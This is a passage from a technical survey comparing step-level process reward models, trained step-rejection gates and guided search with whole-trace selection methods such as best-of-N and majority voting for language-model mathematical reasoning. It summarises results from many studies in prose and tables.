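To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, yet a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the language model's labels. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. They suggest this is partly because eight completions give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

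Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, traced the labelling errors to the ability of the model that writes the completions. A weak model fails from correct prefixes, which places the first error too early, while a strong model repairs mistakes, which places it too late. They partly correct for this by dividing the model's success rate after a step by its success rate from scratch, and capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time from scratch and still does so after a given step, the step scores 1. This correction, together with more tolerant labels near the suspected error, raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

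*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses sampling noise by training a PRM to predict the distribution of the success rate. The PRM outputs an expected rate and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. Discounting unreliable scores improved best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the underlying model.

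### A large decline made of small changes

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, measured recoverability at each paragraph break in a trace by Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. Recoverability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, with some temporary rises, but no change from one break to the next was large enough to distinguish from sampling noise.

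The average change was about −0.05. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two success rates near $\mu$ in 80% of attempts, one needs approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

rollouts from each prefix. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% detection rate. With $\mu=0.5$, the hardest case, and $\delta=0.05$, the numerator is 3.92 and the denominator is 0.0025, so $n$ is 1,568.

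| Change in success rate | Rollouts needed from each prefix |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,568 |
| 0.10 | 392 |
| 0.20 | 98 |
| 0.50 | 16 |

Sixteen rollouts can therefore reliably detect only a step that changes the success rate by about 0.5. The total decline of 0.703 is much easier to detect because it is more than five times its standard error, which would be about 0.125 with 16 rollouts at each end.

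Across three models and five sets of competition problems, 16 rollouts per prefix were enough to detect 24.0% of the changes in the chance of success between neighbouring prefixes for Qwen3-14B, 18.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A conventional significance test could flag 2.3% of changes by chance alone.

The 1,600-rollout figure is for a change of average size, and some steps have much larger effects. Qwen3-14B's 24% also suggests that a trace with no resolved changes isn't typical of that model. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 rollouts per prefix, enough to detect changes of about 0.18, and found much more erratic curves. They examined correct traces from six models on AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces contained a sharp rise in recoverability and 5% to 41% contained a sharp drop. They concluded that most of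 the difficulty lies in a few key steps.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern by resampling 100 times at each sentence of 20 traces. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so a few important steps could be hard to find. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) also found that most steps barely changed the chance of success.

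### Why one step usually matters so little

Most steps have small effects because the variance of the final result is divided among them. A prefix's recoverability is the average recoverability of the prefixes that its possible next steps produce. The expected change at each step of an ordinary sampled trace is therefore zero, and the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the final result. If a model solves a problem half the time, that variance is 0.25. Dividing it evenly gives each change a standard deviation of 0.17 in a trace of nine steps and 0.06 in a trace of 63.

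Complete traces are either right or wrong, so on the same problem their values have a standard deviation of 0.5. A verifier choosing among complete traces has options whose true values are much further apart than those of candidate next steps. Complete traces aren't necessarily easier to judge, though, because a wrong one may look convincing.

The zero average also means that traces don't deteriorate simply because they get longer. Xiong and colleagues report that the average loss of recoverability grew with depth, but this probably reflects which traces they measured at each depth. For example, successful traces may finish earlier and drop out of the average. Bachmann and colleagues prove that average recoverability never falls from one step to the next among traces that end correctly.

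These measurements show how hard it is to get accurate labels from rollouts. Developers who train or test a step judge with 16 rollouts per prefix will often be using labels that are mostly noise. The measurements don't show that a small change is impossible to judge, since a reader can spot an arithmetic slip without running 1,600 continuations.

### Most candidates are fine

The benefit of a step-level search depends on how much the possible next steps differ. Xiong and colleagues sampled candidate steps from a single prefix and used 16 rollouts per candidate to estimate recoverability after each of the 27 usable ones. The median was 0.938, and only two candidates were at or below 0.5. In the wider measurements, 6.0% to 11.5% of candidates, depending on the model, were significantly worse than the best one from the same prefix. After correction for sampling noise, the standard deviation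 among candidates was between 0.11 and 0.18, about what the calculation above gives for nine steps.

With such a distribution, searching for the best of eight candidates gains little, because the top few are nearly equal and their ranking depends mostly on errors in the scores. Accepting the first candidate unless it looks bad takes less compute. Replacing a bad candidate is worthwhile only if the steps before it can still lead to a correct answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled from just before traces went wrong and found correct alternatives for some failures but not for others.

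Accumulated damage is easier to measure, but it is little help in choosing among candidate next steps, because all candidates from a damaged prefix share the earlier damage. A low score might still be a good reason to backtrack.

For the same reason, a judge can do well on an ordinary test without being useful in a search. Suppose an easy problem has nine good candidate steps and one bad one, while a hard problem has one good candidate and nine bad ones. A judge gives every candidate for the easy problem the same high score and every candidate for the hard problem the same low score. If we pick a good and a bad candidate at random from the combined set and count ties as half, the judge ranks the good one higher 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when both candidates come from the same problem.

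Kazemnejad and colleagues found this weakness in value networks, which predict the chance of success during reinforcement learning. The networks barely beat random guessing when ranking alternative next steps from the same prefix. Xiong and colleagues found that judges that scored well on pooled candidates didn't necessarily distinguish candidates from the same prefix. Best-of-N also compares candidates within one problem, so recognising difficulty doesn't help there either. However, the whole traces it compares usually differ more in value than alternative next steps do.

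### Training a model to reject its own steps

Xiong and colleagues' remedy, Self-Step Rejection, trains a gate that accepts or rejects each new step. The gate is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model that writes the solution. The adapter is off while the model writes and on while it judges, so the original model doesn't change.

The training labels come from accumulated damage.

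1. Estimate the model's success rate from scratch and set a barrier at 70% of it. For a rate of 0.9, the barrier is 0.63.
2. Follow a sampled trace, estimating recoverability after each step with 8 rollouts, or up to 16 if the result is close to the barrier.
3. Label a step "accept" if the estimate is clearly above the barrier, and leave it out if the result is still unclear.
4. Label the first step clearly below the barrier "reject", then stop.

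They stop because the earlier damage may be the only reason later steps have low recoverability. However, the step that crosses the barrier isn't always the one that did the most harm. A trace's recoverability could fall from 0.90 to 0.66 in one step and then to 0.58 in the next, and only the second step would be labeled "reject". "Clearly" is also a lenient standard, since the estimate only has to be one standard error from the barrier.

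A second part of the training compares accepted and rejected candidates from the same prefix and teaches the gate to score the accepted one higher, so the gate can't succeed just by recognising hard problems. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the gate makes decisions throughout eight solutions to each problem, and training favours those in solutions that did better than the average of the eight.

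When solving a new problem, the model writes about nine steps of up to 2,048 tokens each. If the gate rejects a step, the model tries again from the same prefix. It can make up to eight attempts at each position and discard up to 12 steps in total. With Qwen3-14B, the gate rejected 21% of candidate steps.

In one AIME problem about filling a grid with numbers, the gate rejected a step that assumed a rule the problem didn't contain. It later rejected a step that set up the count but didn't complete it. This second step may not have contained an error, but its replacement completed the count, and the model went on to reach the right answer.

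### Results against whole-trace methods

Xiong and colleagues tested the gate on 293 problems from five competition sets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five sets and the number of generated tokens relative to a single trace. In universal self-consistency (USC), the model reads its eight solutions and chooses the most consistent one. LATTS uses a separate verifier to reject steps. Random rejection discards steps without evaluating them.

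| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Token cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 54.5 | 25.1 | 56.7 | 1 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 62.4 | 30.2 | 70.6 | 7.34–8.11 |
| Majority vote with early stopping | 63.2 | 28.5 | 70.1 | 4.47–6.23 |
| Best of 8 by ORM | 61.3 | 32.5 | 67.7 | 7.34–8.11 |
| Best of 8 by PRM | 54.6 | 24.2 | 58.1 | 7.34–8.11 |
| USC over 8 | 65.1 | 13.6 | 70.5 | 7.40–8.27 |
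| External step verifier (LATTS) | 56.2 | 24.8 | 56.3 | 1.11–1.14 |
| Random rejection | 54.5 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 1.14–1.26 |
| Trained gate | 64.6 | 30.5 | 66.8 | 1.21–1.40 |

The gate scored 5.4 to 10.1 points higher than a single pass and generated 21% to 40% more tokens. It beat a majority vote over eight traces with Qwen3-14B and roughly matched it with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sampling even two complete traces would use more tokens than the gate, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two traces.

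For each of the three models, at least one whole-trace method scored higher than the gate, by 0.5, 2.0 and 3.8 points, so the gate doesn't replace whole-trace selection when accuracy matters more than compute. With gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote solved 93.0% of the easier OlymMATH problems, compared with 81.7% for the gate, but the gate solved more of the harder ones, 45.7% compared with 37.0%. Voting can only return the answer a model gives most often, while better steps can change which answer that is. The comparison doesn't include voting over traces written with the gate, which would combine the two methods.

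Random rejection gives a rough idea of the noise in these results. Discarding steps at random shouldn't change a model's accuracy on average, yet the scores differed from a single pass by 0, −4.2 and +3.6 points. The gate's gains are larger than these differences, but its deficits against the best whole-trace methods are not. Three of the five sets contain only 30 to 33 problems, so one AIME problem changes the overall average by 0.67 points.

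The poor results of random rejection and LATTS suggest that the benefit comes from the trained judge and not from resampling itself. Further tests with Qwen3-14B support this. Removing the comparison of candidates from the same prefix lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 58.5%, and removing the final reinforcement stage lowered it to 60.0%. Labelling every step below the barrier as bad, including those that only inherited damage from earlier steps, lowered accuracy to 57.1% and raised compute to 1.62 times that of a single pass.

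Step length mattered even more. Accuracy was about 64% to 65% with steps of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but it fell to 54.4% with 512-token steps and 54.7% with 256-token steps, which was no better than a single pass. Xiong and colleagues suggest that short steps create too many decisions. Shorter steps also make the candidates more alike in value, so the gate has smaller differences to detect. These results provide little support for judging every line or sentence. A 2,048-token step is longer than many complete solutions in older studies.

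The gate improved each decision less than its offline test suggests. In that test, accepted candidates had a recoverability 0.121 higher than the average for their prefix. The same improvement at all nine steps would add up to more than 100 percentage points. The actual gain of 10 points corresponds to about 0.011 per step. The offline test probably used prefixes where the choice mattered more than usual, whereas most decisions in a real solution make little difference.

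The gate's main extra requirement is training, which took about 200 hours per model on a node of H200 GPUs, while majority voting needs none. For Qwen3-14B, solving all the test problems on six GPUs took 1.26 hours with the gate and 8.81 hours with majority voting. If the training node had eight GPUs, the gate would save as much GPU time as its training used after roughly 10,000 problems. None of the alternatives retrained the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same training effort would have helped more if used to improve the model itself.

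The study covers only mathematics with checkable answers and models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems. Its labels and rewards depend only on final answers, so a lucky guess counts as success. Bachmann and colleagues found that in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct AIME traces, recoverability stayed near zero until a late jump, which they link almost entirely to guessing. A gate trained on such outcomes could learn to keep steps that lead to correct guesses but could be worthless on tasks that require a valid proof.

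## Head-to-head trials of step-guided search and whole-trace sampling

A flawed step judge can still be worth using if it beats the alternatives, which can be tested directly by running guided search and whole-trace methods on the same problems. Guided search did well in the first trials, in 2023. Whole-trace methods did better in most later trials, with some recent exceptions.

### Early successes

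Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with a beam search. After each step, GPT-4 judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and the search kept the five best partial solutions. Sampling 100 chains of thought per puzzle produced a correct one for only 49% of the puzzles, so even a perfect selector would have fallen far short of the search. The search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle and the 100 samples about 6,700.

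The puzzle suits step-level judgement unusually well. A solution has only three steps, so the search prunes very few times, and a judge can check a partial solution by trying combinations of the few numbers that remain.

Xie and colleagues tried self-evaluation guided beam search on a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's Codex model wrote solutions as Python programs and judged them step by step. On GSM8K, the search raised the accuracy of a single solution from 72.0% to 80.2%. But it sampled 16 candidates from each prefix and used 27,700 tokens per problem, compared with 300 for an ordinary solution. A majority vote over ordinary solutions reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens. Voting over several searched traces gave the best result, 85.5%, but used 550,000 tokens per problem.

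They also compared the two methods using roughly equal numbers of tokens, with Llama-2 13B and only two candidates per prefix. The token count for the search included the text the model read while judging. Search followed by a vote beat an ordinary majority vote on all five sets of arithmetic problems, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. On GSM8K, it scored 46.1% with 12,600 tokens, while the ordinary vote scored 41.8% with 13,900. On two sets of commonsense questions, the search method lost by 0.4 points.

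The self-evaluation scores explain much of this difference, since they clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones in arithmetic but barely did so for commonsense questions. With Codex on GSM8K, the gain from search also grew with solution length, from 5.5 points on the shortest solutions to 9.8 on those with nine or more steps. Longer solutions offer more chances to catch an error, and at this length the benefit apparently outweighed the extra risk of pruning mistakes.

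These results are good evidence that step judgements can help, but the method that performed best with equal compute also used whole-trace selection. It pruned prefixes during the search and then voted over the remaining traces.

### Setting the judge's accuracy by design

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used a simulated judge whose accuracy they could control. CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL database queries and Python programs for GSM8K problems. The judge scored each result by comparing it with the correct one, then reversed the score with a fixed probability.

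One study compared reranking (best-of-N with five complete programs) with a form of Monte Carlo tree search that built programs one line or clause at a time. In the tree search, the judge scored only complete programs. The model completed each partial program in multiple ways, and the new step received the highest score among the completed versions.

Reranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than reranking when the judge was at most 80% accurate, then improved sharply and overtook it at 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because of the completions it had to generate.

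Taking the highest score makes the search sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a step is bad and all five of its completions are wrong. A judge with 80% accuracy will give at least one of them a high score 67% of the time, which makes the step look good. A judge with 90% accuracy will do so 41% of the time. The theory predicts the same lucky-score effect for wide searches.

Even with a perfect judge, tree search did only modestly better than reranking. On Spider, the easier of two SQL datasets, tree search solved 76.2% of the problems, compared with 71.0% for reranking. On Bird, the harder dataset, it solved 29.3%, compared with 27.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

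The real judges were language models that were given the result of running each program. On the SQL tasks, they ranked a correct program above a wrong one 80% to 90% of the time, close to the accuracy at which tree search began to do better in the simulation. With the judge that gave the best reranking results, tree search solved 67.5% of Spider problems and 21.7% of Bird problems, while reranking solved 70.3% and 23.7%. Tree search scored higher on GSM8K, with 51.0% against 47.6% using GPT-3.5 as the judge, but it ran on only 100 of the 500 problems, and the difference was not statistically significant.

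Reranking solved 28 Spider problems that tree search did not. In 17 of them, the judge gave a wrong program a higher score than a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program. The researchers had also tried to save time by having language models judge unfinished programs directly, but the models did this poorly.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that as a process reward model (PRM) improved, the search it guided found more correct answers on MATH500 and used fewer tokens. A poor PRM leads the search into branches that the search later has to abandon.

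### What happens as the number of samples grows

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether search keeps its advantage as the number of samples increases. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve GSM8K and MATH problems, and guided beam search with either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd or a value model trained only on whether complete solutions were correct.

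Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of $b$ complete traces from beam search with that of $b$ independently sampled traces. The beam search had width $b$ and selected from $8b$ candidates at each step. They increased $b$ from 1 to 32 and averaged the results over three runs.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search beat ordinary sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each used one trace. Search had fallen behind by 16 traces and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, value-guided search was also clearly better with one trace, but sampling caught up at four traces and led by about 20 points at 32.

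The table shows the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath at each of the five difficulty levels in MATH. A positive number means search had higher coverage. For the last two rows, the researchers left the tested level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 trace | Value model, 32 traces | PRM, 1 trace | PRM, 32 traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
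| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 traces, step-guided search generally trailed whole-trace sampling by more on hard problems than on easy ones, and by even more on difficulty levels missing from the training data. Hard problems are where developers would most like search to help, because ordinary samples seldom solve them.

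### Viable prefixes that the search threw away

Yu and colleagues then examined why searches guided by the value model failed with a beam of eight. They completed every candidate prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as viable if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the search reached a step where it had viable candidates and discarded all of them. In the remaining failures, the model wrote no viable candidate at some step. They didn't repeat this analysis for the PRM.

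Some of the discarded prefixes were probably of little use, since one lucky completion was enough for a prefix to count as viable. So although the percentages show that selection was the main weakness, they don't show how many problems a better verifier would have solved.

Yu and colleagues increased the number of first-step candidates to as many as 256. More problems then had at least one viable candidate, but the verifiers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The verifiers also erred most often where viable prefixes were rare.

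They then chose the surviving prefixes at random, with better odds for higher scores. At the highest of their three settings, a prefix with score $v$ had a weight proportional to $e^{v/10}$. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the top candidate's weight is at most about 10% more than the bottom one's, so all candidates are almost equally likely to be chosen. Sampling this way still kept a viable prefix more often than the value model's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the levels left out of training.

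One likely reason is that the top-ranked candidates often resemble one another and share a mistake, while a random selection is more varied. The test covered individual pruning decisions, so it doesn't show that a whole search with random pruning would give better answers.

Scoring one completion of each prefix, instead of the prefix itself, also increased how often the same value model kept a viable prefix. The increase was 1.7 percentage points on MATH and 6.0 points on the level 4 problems that were missing from training. The model apparently scored reasoning more accurately when its input included the rest of the solution.

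### What the crossover means for the final answer

Yu and colleagues measured only coverage. Without an exact checker, a vote or a verifier still has to pick one answer from the 32 traces, which could erase much of sampling's lead.

Search also lowers coverage by producing similar traces. If a beam kept 8 of 64 candidates at random, any two survivors would have a 7 in 63 chance of coming from the same parent, and after ten such prunings 69% of pairs would share at least their first step. Each trace would be as likely to be correct as an ordinary sample, but the eight would tend to succeed or fail together. Some of search's deficit would therefore remain even if the verifier were no worse than chance.

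However, the comparison allows search more computation, because it matches the methods by number of finished traces. Search generates eight candidate steps for every one it keeps, so producing one trace takes about as much generated text as eight ordinary samples.

On MATH, four samples had higher coverage than value-guided search with four traces, so eight samples must also have had higher coverage than search with one trace. But unlike the single searched trace, the eight samples need a selector to choose the final answer, so the experiment can't show which method gives better final answers for the same number of tokens.

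In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared final answers rather than coverage. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on MATH, using a PRM both to guide beam search and to choose among complete traces (best-of-N). Beam search was better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and best-of-N often overtook it. The crossover therefore isn't only a result of measuring coverage.

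Snell and colleagues' results by difficulty were more favourable to search than those of Yu and colleagues. On easy problems, additional search lowered accuracy, probably because it exploited errors in the process reward model. On problems of intermediate difficulty, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest problems neither method made much progress. The measure used may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, since best-of-N has to identify correct traces as well as produce them. Snell and colleagues recommend choosing the method according to the estimated difficulty of the problem. They found that this approach could match best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation.

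### The same PRM used early or late

Cinquin and colleagues gave search and best-of-N the same verifier, so the two methods differed mainly in when they used it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated solutions to 23 sets of mathematics problems, and a PRM of the same size scored them. The table shows average accuracy and total tokens generated.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
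| Best of 8, by last step's score | 72.7 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes with 6 candidates each | 71.8 | 202 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

The differences among most methods were small. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they used 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens. At least one of the eight traces was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so better selection among the existing traces could have raised accuracy by up to 7 points.

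Greedy search with six candidates used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower, which is a reasonable trade-off when tokens are limited. Increasing the number of candidates to 20 more than tripled token use and slightly lowered accuracy.

Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that varied how many candidates it sampled. It estimated how much another candidate was likely to improve the best score so far, and stopped when the expected improvement was too small to justify sampling one. This rule is sensible if the scores are accurate. The search's two versions scored 70.5% and 71.4%, significantly below best-of-8, so searching harder for a high PRM score didn't lead to more correct answers.

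Best-first search did badly for a different reason. It always continues the highest-scoring unfinished prefix in the tree, so it can keep returning to early prefixes without finishing any trace. Only 53% of its searches reached a complete solution.

The average for Monte Carlo tree search is misleading because one set of multiple-choice science questions pulls it down. Tree search scored 31.7% on that set, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. Without it, the averages would be 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8. This version of tree search completes each new prefix and uses the PRM's score only at the end of the trace, so it also relies on judgements of whole traces, but it uses far more tokens to obtain them.

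### Changing the beam as a trace grows

If early scores are the least reliable, a search can be more cautious at the start. *PRM-BAS* (2025) does this for problems that combine text and images. Its PRM had the highest training error on early steps, so the beam starts wide and narrows according to

$$b_t=\max(b_0-kt,\ \epsilon),$$

where $b_0$ is the initial width, $k$ is the rate at which it shrinks and $\epsilon$ is the minimum width. A beam that starts at eight and loses two prefixes per step would have widths of 8, 6, 4 and 2. This saves computation in later steps, when the PRM has more to go on.

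Very long traces may pose a different problem for step-guided search. *Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM when models wrote long chains of thought. The expected quality of the steps either rose to a peak and then fell, or fell from the beginning. The paper's method detects the peak by measuring how many standard deviations PRM scores are from nearby scores, and stops the search there. It outperformed both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes.

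The decline needs explaining, because a model's average chance of success doesn't fall merely because an ordinary sampled trace gets longer. Models may often keep writing after they have done the useful work, so later steps add little. Or the search may have selected prefixes with inflated scores, which then drop back as the trace continues. Early stopping could help in either case.

### Trials that search won

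Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compared best-of-8 with a greedy search over eight candidates per step, using Qwen2.5-7B to generate the solutions. They tested six existing verifiers with each method. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 scored higher than greedy search with every verifier, by 0.2 to 3.9 points.

The paper's own verifier, GPRM, reversed the result, but only when it was given the text that followed each candidate step. With the 4-billion-parameter version, guided search scored 48.6% when GPRM was given only the prefix and 55.0% when the search first completed each candidate. Best-of-8 with the same verifier scored 50.0%. In effect, the search with completions compares eight complete traces at every step, keeps only the next step from the best one, and repeats from there, so it can use what follows a step to judge it without committing to the whole trace.

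This took 261,532 tokens per problem, including the verifier's input and output, compared with 162,755 for best-of-8. At the same number of tokens per trace, 261,532 tokens would be enough for about 13 complete traces instead of 8. The paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal token counts.

The advantage also depends heavily on one set of 40 problems from the AMC, an American high-school competition. In the main comparison, GPRM-4B scored 63.0% on this set with best-of-8 and 85.0% with search. Across the other five sets, its average rose only from 47.3% to 49.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter version's average rose from 48.4% to 48.6%. The result shows that a verifier with access to a continuation can make guided search competitive, but it doesn't show that search generally leads by five points.

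In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a broader advantage for search. They compared four methods on mathematics problems as the amount of generation per question increased. Monte Carlo tree search performed best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority vote.

The order changed when they measured time instead. Best-of-N was ahead when time was short, because it is simple and fast, and tree search overtook it only with more time. Complete traces don't depend on one another, so a computer can generate them in parallel, whereas a search has to wait for its judgements before choosing which prefix to continue. A developer who pays by the token might therefore reasonably choose a different method from one whose users are waiting for an answer.

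Their PRM may have been better than many of those in the other trials. The researchers trained it on two combined sets of step labels, keeping only the examples on which several language models agreed about where the error was. It selected better answers in best-of-N than PRMs trained on either original set. Tree search also completes traces before updating its estimates, as in the trials by Chen, White and colleagues and by Cinquin and colleagues.

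### Why the trials disagree

The clearest difference between the trials that search won and those it didn't is the quality of the judge. Search won when the judge could test a prefix almost exactly, as in the Game of 24, or when a simulated judge was at least 90% accurate. GPRM gained most of its advantage from reading a continuation. Search guided by conventional PRMs, which score an unfinished prefix directly, usually did no better than using the same PRM to score finished traces. A judge can also reject only the steps that look bad instead of ranking every candidate, as Xiong and colleagues' trained gate does.

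The winner can also depend on how a comparison measures resource use. A search that keeps $k$ prefixes and samples $n$ continuations of each generates about as much text as $kn$ complete traces. By this estimate, the beam search by Cinquin and colleagues should use three times as much compute as best-of-8, but it used 2.5 times as much. Counting only the $k$ finished traces leaves out most of this compute, and counting tokens leaves out the time spent waiting between steps.

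The trials also measure success differently. Search looks worst when the trials measure coverage with many samples. It looks best against a single ordinary trace, but that comparison is little help in judging whether the extra computation was used well. Comparisons of final answers at similar token counts are the most useful for a developer, and their results are mixed. Search with voting won on arithmetic in the trials by Xie and colleagues, while greedy search with six candidates did slightly worse than best-of-8 in those by Cinquin and colleagues.

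Most of the trials used generators of 7 to 13 billion parameters on problems with short solutions, and these models rarely go back to correct themselves. A stronger model may recover from a bad step without help, which would make pruning that step less useful, and it may also be a better judge. The trials vary the model, the verifier and the problems together, so they can't separate these effects.

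| Study | Task | Judge | Measure of budget | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yao and colleagues | Game of 24 | GPT-4 itself | Generated tokens | Step search |
| Xie and colleagues | Arithmetic | The same model | Tokens, including judging | Step search followed by a vote |
| Xie and colleagues | Commonsense questions | The same model | Tokens, including judging | Majority vote, by 0.4 points |
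| Chen, White and colleagues | SQL and GSM8K programs | Simulated, reading completed programs | Unequal; tree search 10 to 20 times slower | Reranking up to 80% judge accuracy, tree search from about 90% |
| Snell and colleagues | MATH | PRM | Amount of generation | Beam search at small budgets, often best-of-N at large ones |
| Yu and colleagues | GSM8K and MATH | PRM or value model | Finished traces | Search with one trace, sampling with 32 (by coverage) |
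| Cinquin and colleagues | 23 mathematics sets | PRM | Unequal; tokens reported | Best-of-8, though not significantly ahead of beam or Monte Carlo tree search |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | Mathematics with long traces | PRM | Not comparable with the other trials | Search with early stopping |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | PRM | Generation or elapsed time | Tree search, except when time is short |
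| Zhang, Jiao and colleagues | Six mathematics sets | GPRM, reading a continuation | Unequal; search used 61% more tokens | Step search |

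## Comparisons of process and outcome reward models

In best-of-N selection, process and outcome reward models both score complete traces, so comparing them shows how useful step scores are, separate from any harm caused by pruning.

### Two early comparisons in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by final answer. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. This was too little data to train a verifier from scratch, so they initialized the PRM with the ORM's parameters.

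Each verifier then chose among 96 solutions to every test problem, using a vote in which a solution counted in proportion to its score.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM's lead in final answers is about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose working contained a mistake. It is based on 200 solutions per method, so the two verifiers differ by about two solutions on this measure.

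The ORM had apparently learned to check steps without any step labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer and comparing it with the one given. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer.

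Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for step labels on the harder MATH problems. Their PRM picked correct solutions more often than their ORM for any number of candidates up to 1,860, and its lead grew with the number. The ORM was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The ORM did worse than the vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, but its lead on competition mathematics put it ahead overall.

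The two verifiers had very different training data. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem. The PRM's training set was about a tenth of that size and consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with smaller models, in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. They trained three kinds of verifier on identical solutions:

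1. one with a label for each step up to the first mistake
2. one with a single label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
3. one with a single label per solution, based on the final answer

The verifier with step labels was the best at choosing among 500 solutions at every training set size. The second verifier did noticeably better than the third, because final-answer labels give credit to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which of the two is the appropriate outcome baseline. They prefer the second because they think MATH has an unusual number of such solutions, but they leave the choice to the reader.

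I think the second comparison is also more informative about step labels. Both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is right. For a wrong solution, step labels also show where the first mistake is, so any remaining advantage of step labels comes from knowing that location.

The two studies are compatible. In the controlled test, verifiers trained on a few step labels were similar to those trained on many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had made roughly the same comparison.

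### Four verifiers in 14 domains

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether the advantage of step labels extends beyond mathematics. They also compared classifier verifiers, which output a score directly, with generative verifiers, which write a critique of the solution and then a verdict. A generative verifier's score is the probability it gives to a favourable verdict, averaged over several critiques.

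| Verifier | What it learns from | How it scores a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier ORM | One label per trace | A single probability |
| Classifier PRM | Labels up to the first wrong step | The lowest step score |
| Generative ORM | Critiques whose verdict matches the trace's label | Probability of "yes" after a critique of the whole trace |
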